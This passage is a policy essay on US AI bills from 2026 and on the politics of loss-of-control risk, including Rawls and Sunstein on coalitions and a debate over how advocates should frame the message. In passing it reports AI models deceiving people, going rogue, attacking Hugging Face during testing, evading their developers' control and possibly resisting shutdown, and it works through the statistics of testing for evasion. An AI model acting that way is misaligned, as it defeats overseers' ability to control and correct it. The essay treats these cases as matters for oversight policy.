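The Foundation for American Innovation came close to doing this in April. It called the draft a non-starter and thought the copyright title, Title XV, might be the worst departure from the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the White House wanted. The Foundation argued that Title XV could make nearly every major model illegal because it would treat any AI output that "derives from" copyrighted work as infringement. These objections are unrelated to whether people can control AI.

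The Foundation did criticise Title VI directly, mostly over who would do the testing. It agreed that the government needs to be able to evaluate advanced models. But the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models with companies' consent, and the Foundation saw no reason to set up a competing, compulsory programme at the Energy Department without extra money. It also worried about the security of the model weights. The Energy Department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons.

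The security objection is reasonable but not decisive. Title VI allows the department to ask for weights but doesn't require it to, so officials could test a model on its developer's own computers. The Foundation's case for keeping all testing voluntary looks weaker since the Hugging Face attack, which happened three months later during a company's own test, although Title VI might not have prevented the attack either.

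Blackburn made the loss-of-control provisions easier to trade away by including both a compulsory testing programme and the Commerce Department's voluntary centre, which Title IX would write into law. Negotiators who wanted a smaller bill could drop the programme as a duplicate, which would also remove the seven-part definition. They could then keep the voluntary centre and still say the bill provided for AI testing.

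Preemption is harder to bargain over. The name of Blackburn's draft refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", but parts of the draft leave states more room than that suggests. A closing section preserves "generally applicable law", the chatbot title lets states enforce laws that protect users at least as well as it does, and Title VI doesn't mention state law.

Other negotiators have tied safety rules to preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had supported Ohio's bill against AI personhood, praised the draft's focus on loss of control but rejected the deal. In a statement carried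 by ArcaMax, he said states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. An advocate who has promised to protect children can't easily give up the state laws that do so, even on terms that someone concerned only about superintelligence might have accepted.

Senators tried a similar exchange in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block dangerous models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, while overriding state AI laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

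PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported in June that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, thought a requirement to report AI safety incidents would have a better chance of passing on its own than as part of a package.

### The September letter

Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a separate vote on their bill. In their letter about rogue agent swarms, which Solender reported on 15 September, they told congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." When they launched the bill a year earlier, they had talked about jobs, liberties and national security. They now argued for passing it by citing the behaviour of AI systems, which brought their public argument into line with the bill's text.

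They didn't get their vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. President Trump had just called AI takeover a hoax. At the end of the month, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

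Hawley then turned to a different remedy, legal liability. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). When Hawley announced his plan, he said developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

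A recklessness rule suits a populist because it puts a person on trial. A court would examine how a system's builders behaved, whereas officials applying S. 2938 would examine what the system does, whoever built it. Criminal cases would face an extra difficulty, as the law professor Paul Ohm explained at Hawley's hearing, because prosecutors often have to prove intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. The two bills would work well together, and Blumenthal was still urging senators to support S. 2938 at that hearing.

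### A ban from the left

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to stop superintelligence altogether. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sanders's office issued on 3 September, they promised to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control." The phrase combines a populist villain, the oligarchs, with the original concern about losing control of AI.

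Senator Sanders's office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives the definition. A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests:

- It matches or exceeds human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

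Much of the first test repeats S. 2938, down to the words "can easily be modified to exhibit". Sanders and Casar may have copied it from Hawley and Blumenthal or found it in a common source. But under S. 2938 a system must also be able to work autonomously and potentially modify itself, while Sanders and Casar would ban a system for its breadth of ability alone. Some models on sale in late 2026 arguably already match humans across a broad range of tasks, so a court might find that the ban covers products people use every day.

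Their list of forbidden "precursor characteristics" raises the same difficulty. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it includes the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to modify the system's own functions, and to deceive humans. OpenAI's o1 had already shown the capacity to deceive people in 2024. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors presumably mean something narrower, which they would need to put in writing.

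The rest of the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on an international ban.

Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. His argument combines distrust of an elite with that elite's own warning, which Steve Bannon does only sometimes. Sanders compared a possible disaster to Chernobyl or a pandemic, which is milder than the bill, whose definition covers the disempowerment of humanity. The bill is also better than the slogan on the third of the five questions. In the slogan, the blame falls on oligarchs, but the ban applies to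 every "person or entity", so even a well-intentioned charity couldn't build superintelligence.

Steinhauser credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". That week, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Anyone who learned the word from him would think Sanders and Casar wanted to ban AI.

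### Sponsors who don't blame anyone

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), published by Lieu's office, Lieu calls it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the government has clear authority to shut down rogue models. Moran said that AI will keep advancing, "and it should". Someone could understand the bill's purpose from these two statements alone, and neither relies on a villain.

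The bill is narrower than the argument behind it. It deals with what the government may do after a model has gone wrong, whereas testers under S. 2938 would try to find the problem first. Legal authority to switch off a superintelligence would be of little use if it had already found a way to prevent the shutdown. A clear procedure would be useful for the systems of 2026, which people can still deactivate.

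Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, has the more careful loss-of-control language. *The FRONTIER Act* (Representative Trahan's office, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident, and includes a model "evading control" of its developer as one way this could happen. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Representative Trahan's office, 2026) lists loss of control among these incidents, along with a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe.

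*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, points out that the bill would require a company to report a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The analysis also criticizes the bill for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events.

A bill can also name the original concern in its title but do little about it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have a federal agency publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, Common Dreams notes, so companies could ignore them.

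### Text and law

| Bill | Sponsors | Loss-of-control clause | Public justification | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Seven-part definition; tests for scheming | Jobs, liberties and security in 2025; rogue agents in 2026 | Introduced, not passed |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | Copied from S. 2938 | Children, creators, communities, censorship | Published as a draft in March 2026 |
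| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Power to order a shutdown | Rogue models | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Evading the developer's control; incident reports | Federal oversight of frontier AI | Introduced, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban on superintelligence; pause | Oligarchs building machines humans cannot control | Unveiled, not passed |
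| California's frontier AI law | State legislature | Evading the developer's control | Catastrophic risk | Law |

The wording in the last row, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, is very close to the FRONTIER Act's. California's definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and also lists a model "evading the control" of its developer. California passed its law in 2025, so the House sponsors seem to have borrowed from it rather than from Hawley. The enacted clause is much narrower than the seven-part definition. It excludes an overlong answer, but it also excludes an escape that does only modest damage.

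By June 2026 Illinois legislators had passed a frontier safety bill too, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Conservative sponsors in other states have mostly addressed other problems. The Ohio and Missouri bills would deny AI legal personhood, and their closest provision to controlling a dangerous system is Ohio's requirement that developers prioritise safety mechanisms. Republican Doug Fiefia sponsored the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which deals with transparency and whistleblowers. Protecting whistleblowers could help indirectly, because a company's staff may be the first to notice a model evading its controls.

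### After the election

All the federal bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set up guardrails fast. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party still considered action urgent.

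In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan they could start on their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He mentioned entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water. To keep AI systems from advancing "beyond our ability to control them," he also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which systems improve themselves or build better successors. Such a ban could close the gap S. 2938 leaves for AIs that design their successors.

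Van Hollen responded by promising to advance bipartisan bills, including measures to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He said the American people should decide how AI develops, "not a small handful of tech leaders." The final wording will determine whether the evaluations cover whether a model evades its developers, or only whether it helps hackers and terrorists.

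By Hickenlooper's count, Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. They would still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require, and Trump could veto the result. Hawley is an obvious person to ask, since he has already backed S. 2938. The drafters could copy that bill's text as quickly as Blackburn did, though they should define "operators" first.

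## Can a coalition last when its members agree on policy but not on reasons?

In 2027, Senate Democrats will need votes from Republicans who may have quite different reasons for wanting an AI law. The same difficulty arose outside Congress on 15 September 2026, when Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon shared a stage in Washington. Both demanded curbs on AI companies, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China and Bannon wanted China cut off from American technology. Two theories, one from political philosophy and one from law, help predict when an alliance like this will last.

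### Rawls on agreement that survives a change of power

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the Harvard philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can stay united when its citizens permanently disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He answered that citizens can accept the same basic rules of justice, each for their own moral reasons. One citizen may support religious toleration because her faith teaches that belief must be free. Another may support it because of Kant's or Mill's philosophy, and a third may value political freedom without any larger doctrine. Rawls compared the shared rules to theorems that people reach from different premises.

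He contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement like a treaty between rival states, which each state keeps only while it serves its interests. Rawls distinguishes the two by asking what each party would do if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so any tolerance between them would last only until one side was strong enough to end it. Rawls therefore expects an agreement to survive a shift in power if every party supports it on its merits, and to collapse if it depends on a balance of forces.

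Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, not its ordinary laws, and he accepted that people often cooperate within those institutions out of self-interest. He also thought that a *modus vivendi* could grow into a real consensus over generations, because most people's larger beliefs are loose enough to adjust and successful cooperation builds trust. He suggested that it is hard to keep believing people are damned after dealing fairly with them for a long time.

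### Sunstein on settling the case without the principle

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on a particular result and a modest reason for it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because ecosystems depend on them, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without deciding who is right.

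*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstraction can reach agreement by moving to something more specific. One of its examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. The seven members couldn't agree on whether sentences should reflect what criminals deserve or deter future crime, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had already been giving.

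Such agreements are stable partly because they make defeat bearable. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world," as Sunstein puts it, and they may win next time. The agreements run into trouble in cases that their wording doesn't settle. Judges applying a ban on selling babies had to decide whether it covered a couple who had hired a surrogate mother, which required asking why the ban existed. The majority thought surrogacy was different because the child would not have existed without the arrangement, while the dissenting judges saw the same dangers in both. Sunstein thinks a modest account of a rule's purpose is usually enough to settle such cases. His theory implies that an agreement will fail when that account isn't enough and people need the deeper reasons they had agreed to leave out.

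People can also do the reverse and agree on an abstract phrase, such as "pro-human", while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives the example of freedom of speech and considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions. Legislators do something similar when they tell an agency to make "feasible" rules and leave officials to decide what that means.

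### The Pro-Human Assembly

Several hundred people attended the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly, according to Stan's *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (2026). The day before the event, Axios had announced speakers including the Archbishop of San Francisco, Senator Marsha Blackburn, union leaders, and Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic.

Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and said that regulating it was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon, who spoke next, said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But Curi reports that he wanted to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party, giving it no chips and no "free ride off American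 technology". The two also disagreed about who should act at home. Sanders was about to introduce a bill, while Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said the answer was "going to have to be executive action."

Bannon and Sanders agree most clearly on requiring approval of AI models before deployment, a narrower demand than anything in those speeches. Bannon had signed a letter in May asking the government to require such approval for potentially dangerous models, and the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled eight days after the Assembly would also require it. Both men could support that requirement without discussing whether the danger lies in the machine or in the oligarchs, just as Sunstein's conservationists can protect a species without agreeing on why.

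Rawls's test is harder for them to pass. Whoever is president controls how an executive order is used, so Bannon would have to accept that a Democrat might decide which models to approve. Sanders, who called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", would have to accept approvals from Trump's officials in the meantime. If each man wants the power to exist only while his own side holds it, they have a *modus vivendi*. Power has been shifting since the midterm elections.

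### Why it was easier to block a law

Sanders and Bannon had been on the same side before, in 2025, when House Republicans passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opponents of the moratorium who had very little in common. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a new law protecting children, and her legislature wouldn't meet again for two years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that the moratorium violated states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors said they supported Trump's vision of American AI dominance but wanted to keep their power to protect citizens. Bannon didn't want "tech bros" to escape regulation for a decade.

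They didn't have to believe that AI might escape human control, or even agree on what was wrong with it. They all opposed the same text, and defeating it would leave the law unchanged, so they didn't have to define a dangerous model, fund an agency or decide what to do when a company broke the rules.

Even so, the opponents' different reasons gave the moratorium's supporters a chance to divide them. Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. Opponents who were only concerned about an exempted law could then have left the coalition. The compromise failed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

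That vote makes the alliance look more united than it was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that everyone had realised the moratorium lacked the votes, so some senators who had liked it presumably joined the winning side. When other negotiators revived preemption in 2026, they offered federal safety rules in return. The opponents of 2025 then had to decide how much they valued those rules, and they could disagree about that even though they all disliked preemption.

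### Which systems does the law cover?

A law that restricts dangerous AI has to define it. A union might start with systems that can do most jobs, a parent with chatbots that befriend children, and a safety researcher with systems that can resist shutdown. Drafters can cover all three in one bill if each has its own clause, but the harder disputes will be about systems that nobody had in mind.

Internal use, which S. 2938's ban on deployment doesn't cover, is a likely example. Suppose a later law required approval to "deploy" a model but didn't define "deploy", and a company used an unapproved model only to design the next one. Officials would face the same sort of problem as the judges in the surrogacy case, because the rule wouldn't apply if it existed to protect customers but should apply if it existed to stop a model from escaping.

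The coalition would divide at a bad time, while a company was waiting to learn whether the law covered internal use and its lawyers were quoting supporters who had talked about consumers. A sentence in the bill stating that it covers internal use would prevent this. Members could agree to that without sharing a theory of AI risk, but somebody has to raise the question before the vote.

### When is a model safe enough?

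Rawls calls an agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess evidence. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 separate opportunities to evade its operators and it takes none of them. If the probability of evasion is *p* each time, the probability of getting this clean result is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.003. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, provided the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. But at that rate, a million such opportunities a day in ordinary use would mean 3,000 evasions a day.

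Three people who voted for a law requiring models to be "safe" could respond differently to the same clean result. One who expects evasions to be minor and easy to reverse might approve the model and require its maker to carry insurance. Another who thinks a single evasion could be permanent would refuse to approve it. The third, a union official worried about layoffs, might regard the result as bad news, since employers will replace more people with a reliable model than with an erratic one.

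Rawls would limit public argument to common sense and uncontroversial science. That doesn't help much here, because researchers still disagree about how to test whether people can control an AI. The coalition could at least set the tests and the pass mark before it sees any results. It would then argue about the standard once, instead of every time a company wanted approval.

### A bargain for each partner

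Opponents of a broad AI law could break up the coalition behind it by satisfying one member at a time. The following offers are invented, but each member would have good reason to consider the one it received.

Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Axios that parents like her would not trade lives for "a bad AI law". Congress might offer her a strong child-safety law, including a ban on companion chatbots for minors, if her allies dropped their demand for compulsory testing for loss of control. She wouldn't have to give up any child-safety measures, but she would have to decide whether a law that didn't require testing of the most powerful models was a bad one, and her son's death would not settle that question.

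Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers has praised an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. The leading AI companies could go further and promise ten years without AI-related layoffs in unionised workplaces if the unions stayed neutral on a pause. A union leader would find that offer very hard to turn down. The best argument for refusing is that a company that loses control of its AI may be unable to keep any promise, but this would persuade only members who understood the risk.

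Congress could declare that no AI is a person, bar AI from marriage and public office, and ban chatbots that pose as clergy. In exchange, church leaders would stop campaigning about how companies train their models. This deal would achieve a great deal for a pastor who mainly objects to machines replacing people, but almost nothing for one who believes that no company has the right to gamble with the human race.

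In June 2026 Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The companies might accept the tax if Sanders gave up the ban on superintelligence. Ordinary Americans would then share the profits, which would address much of his complaint about oligarchs. But if the fund held shares in those companies, a pause would reduce its value, and later Congresses would have a new reason to avoid one. By his own account Sanders should refuse such a deal, because he also told Cappelletti that superintelligence could act independently of human control, and the fund wouldn't change that.

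Trump could require every advanced model to be vetted by officials Bannon trusts and cut off all chip sales to China, but otherwise leave American companies free to build superintelligence. Bannon should be delighted if his objection is to the oligarchs and the Chinese Communist Party, but not if he meant what he said about summoning a demon, because companies could still build superintelligence with federal approval.

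The companies and China might accept a permanent ban on superintelligence, with inspections, if Congress overrode every state law on chatbots and let employers automate any job they could with weaker systems. For a campaigner who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent, the expected loss is about 800 million lives, so the deal would be almost impossible to refuse, however betrayed the parents and unions felt. The safety campaigners who brought this coalition together may therefore have the strongest reason to leave it.

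Sunstein's point about bearable defeats is less comforting here. A union that loses a vote on layoffs can try again after the next election, but people who lost control of a superintelligence might not get another chance. Parents can fairly reply that they don't get another chance with a child either. The partners could protect themselves by agreeing in advance on which provisions none of them will trade away without the others' consent.

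### China

Sanders sees a precedent in the Cold War. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan was an "arch-conservative" but understood that he had to sit down with the communist Mikhail Gorbachev and negotiate a nuclear treaty. Sanders's proposal, like Geoffrey Miller's answer to the China objection, makes most sense if nobody could control a superintelligence. If somebody could, a treaty might give a rival time to catch up, and Bannon's proposal would make more sense.

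Trump told the United Nations the following week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. Some of Bannon's audience also suspect that global agreements lead to world government. Rawls shared Kant's view that a world state would be either oppressive or constantly troubled by civil wars, and wanted principles for cooperation between separate states instead. A treaty that left each country its own government would fit that view.

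The two proposals are partly compatible. Since export controls might make an American slowdown easier, someone who feared losing control of AI could support Bannon's policy for Sanders's reason. Sunstein's method would be to look for a more specific policy than "treaty" or "quarantine". For example, the United States could withhold advanced chips until China let inspectors into its largest data centres. This would give Bannon an immediate cut-off and Sanders a standing offer to Beijing.

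That agreement could hold as long as China refused inspections. If China accepted them, Bannon would have to decide whether he had objected only to uninspected Chinese AI or to all Chinese AI.

People who want a deal with China also disagree about what should be in it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the race but declined to endorse Sanders's ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, resist a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, so the dispute over China also affects what the coalition can do at home.

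Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September and agreed to set up what CBS News calls an "AI safety channel" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the summit launched a dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved. This outcome fell well short of both the pause Sanders had asked for and the quarantine Bannon wanted.

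### Do successful laws need shared reasons?

A coalition that insisted on a common philosophy would probably never pass anything. Laws usually pass because enough people want them, and few sponsors ask why. Sunstein observes that legislation reflects compromises among people who are often self-interested and whose values conflict. He cites laws on endangered species and labour law, which some supporters backed because they thought unions were democratic and others because they wanted industrial peace. In message tests, people likewise supported several AI policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

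Sanders's precedent supports this reply. Reagan and Gorbachev had very different reasons for signing their 1987 treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. In Rawls's terms it was probably a *modus vivendi*, and it lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement that lasted as long would be a major achievement.

The reply is right about many of the measures this coalition wants. Members can require companies to report dangerous incidents without agreeing on why the reports matter, and Congress can amend the rule if it works badly. A permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations, is a much bigger commitment. The ban would have to hold every year while the computers needed to break it became cheaper and the rewards for repealing it grew. If the coalition behind it had a 5 per cent chance of breaking up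 each year, it would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years.

Rawls hoped that people who began with a grudging truce would come to support its terms on principle, but he expected this to take generations. Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade, so a ban would need supporters who already had reasons to keep it when their own side was in power. Those reasons could differ. A Catholic might hold that nobody may risk the whole human race on an experiment, and a nationalist might hold that no country should build something it can't govern. Either could keep supporting the ban after an election or a change of ownership at OpenAI. Someone who supported it only to stop the oligarchs would have no reason to keep it once they were gone.

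## Should advocates adapt the message or state it plainly?

Someone who supports a ban on superintelligence only to stop the oligarchs may never have heard another reason. Advocates choose which reasons people hear, and they disagree about which to give first. Some want to begin with harms the public already worries about, such as lost jobs and children's attachment to chatbots. Others want to say straight away that superintelligence could kill everyone.

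### Starting with familiar harms

Existential risk came last in a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation. They concluded in November 2025 that a popular movement about catastrophe would be hard to build and might backfire. They would rather campaign on jobs, children and relationships to create "policy demand", which means that so many different groups want action that politicians defy the industry's lobbyists.

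Trippenbach and colleagues' main example is a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Public anger could push politicians to require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Once a government had people who could test AI models, it could ask them to look for catastrophic risks too. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one environmental cause. They admit that campaigns could instead stall at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving officials any new ability to deal with a dangerous model.

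*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur, offers a precedent. After the British schoolgirl Molly Russell died, her father spoke out about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm promoted. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than that harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The essay argues that public support for protecting children has kept the Act alive despite a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures.

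So a law can come to cover more than the case that prompted it. But the Act expanded to similar harms, and it still concerns what online services show people or let them do. Officials who enforce it look at products the public uses, whereas a model could escape during a test inside the company.

California is a closer case. In 2025 its legislators passed one law on companion chatbots and another on frontier AI, and the frontier law covers models that evade their developers' control. That law followed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor had vetoed a year earlier and that was drafted partly by people worried about extinction. It didn't grow out of the chatbot law. Anger about chatbots may have helped the frontier law pass, but it probably isn't why the law covers loss of control. The entrepreneur concedes that the essay's "least proven claim" is that rules for familiar harms overlap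 with rules for frontier risks.

### Saying it outright

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) states its message plainly. On its website, MIRI calls human extinction the default consequence of creating superintelligence and says that survival depends on a worldwide moratorium. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote, "We are not exaggerating for effect." In a 2026 statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky endorsed, MIRI again warned of extinction and noted that the policy world had only recently learned of the danger.

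In a 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why it states AI risk plainly. It argued that politicians work by compromise, so unless they understand that a bill is meant to keep humanity alive, they will probably weaken it until it is useless. MIRI also thinks audiences know when someone is manipulating them. It didn't expect every organisation to take the same approach, since many were already building coalitions and it saw room for one that spoke bluntly.

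If MIRI is right about politicians, rules that advocates win by raising other concerns will tend to address those concerns instead of AI risk. For example, a regulator with a small budget and a mandate to protect teenagers will spend its money on protecting them.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, its president, Nate Soares, adds an argument about trust. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction, but the bill they produced, in his summary, more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He thinks this looked suspicious, because people who believed everyone might die would surely ask for more than paperwork. He also quotes Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who objected to AI regulation as if AI were an ordinary young industry. A friend who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version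 might have become law. Soares accepts that the episode fits both views.

Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that it could start within three years.

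### Which approach works?

The evidence for each side comes mostly from different audiences. The entrepreneur's essay describes a trial in which the Social Change Lab asked 3,467 British adults to read about various AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on this index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People usually need somebody to be angry with, so this finding favours messages with a villain. Those messages are also the most likely to leave out the possibility that well-meaning AI developers could fail.

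The essay also says that Seismic found public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. This is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite Seismic's research among polls showing concern steady at around 60 per cent. The questions may have differed, but neither figure is a safe basis for a strategy.

Plain statements have done better at changing beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent among 89 people who answered surveys before and after the Harvard book talk in March 2026. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience was self-selected, and the survey didn't measure what people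 did afterwards.

Soares has evidence from more influential readers. MIRI sought endorsements of his book with Yudkowsky from about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it privately. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports another success, in which the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed a public debate by calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence.

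A plain warning can fail when the audience distrusts the speaker. Evan Hubinger gave a very plain one in September 2026, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took it for a public relations blunder or marketing, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Yet Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had already put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent.

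Each side could be right about its own audience. ControlAI, a British campaign group, used the argument about catastrophe to win public support from more than a hundred parliamentarians, and the entrepreneur calls such work critical. Campaigners could therefore talk to legislators about extinction and to voters about jobs. But voters would then be demanding one thing while experts drafted another, and the voters might feel cheated when they found out. The essay argues for a public that "understands what they're asking for".

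Advocates may not have to choose between warning about catastrophe and talking about immediate harms. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, where reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. *Announcing Humans in Control* already calls for both government action on current harms and international coordination to stop anyone building systems that humans can't control. The group's new leader co-founded the climate group 350.org, so its campaign may also show whether ordinary organising methods work for this message.

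### What do voters mean by "control"?

A campaigner told an online forum that the voters they had talked to were surprisingly open to the idea that people could lose control of AI. A sceptic replied that these voters weren't talking about existential risk. To most people, the sceptic argued, AI is out of control because companies, governments and employers use it on them without asking. The sceptic compared the campaigner to UFO enthusiasts who hear astronomers mention "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers mean that people keep believing in them.

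The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe support the sceptic. Some participants did fit AI into a wider story about losing control, but one from Illinois blamed rich people and "tech bros" who see only dollar signs. Still, some voters evidently do worry about AI itself. Another person in the forum said strangers usually asked whether AI would take their jobs and whether it would take over the world, although they took the question about jobs more seriously.

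The campaigner answered that political allies don't need to share beliefs. UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both campaign for better telescopes, but their alliance works only until they have to decide where to point them. The campaigner gave the example of a movement that came close to stopping AI development. The stop could cause a recession, and people who feared for their jobs would split from people who feared extinction.

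To find out what a voter means, a canvasser could also ask, "Would you still be worried if you trusted the company?" A voter who says no is worried about power. That worry is reasonable, but it is a mistake to count it as support for the extinction argument.

### Who is using whom?

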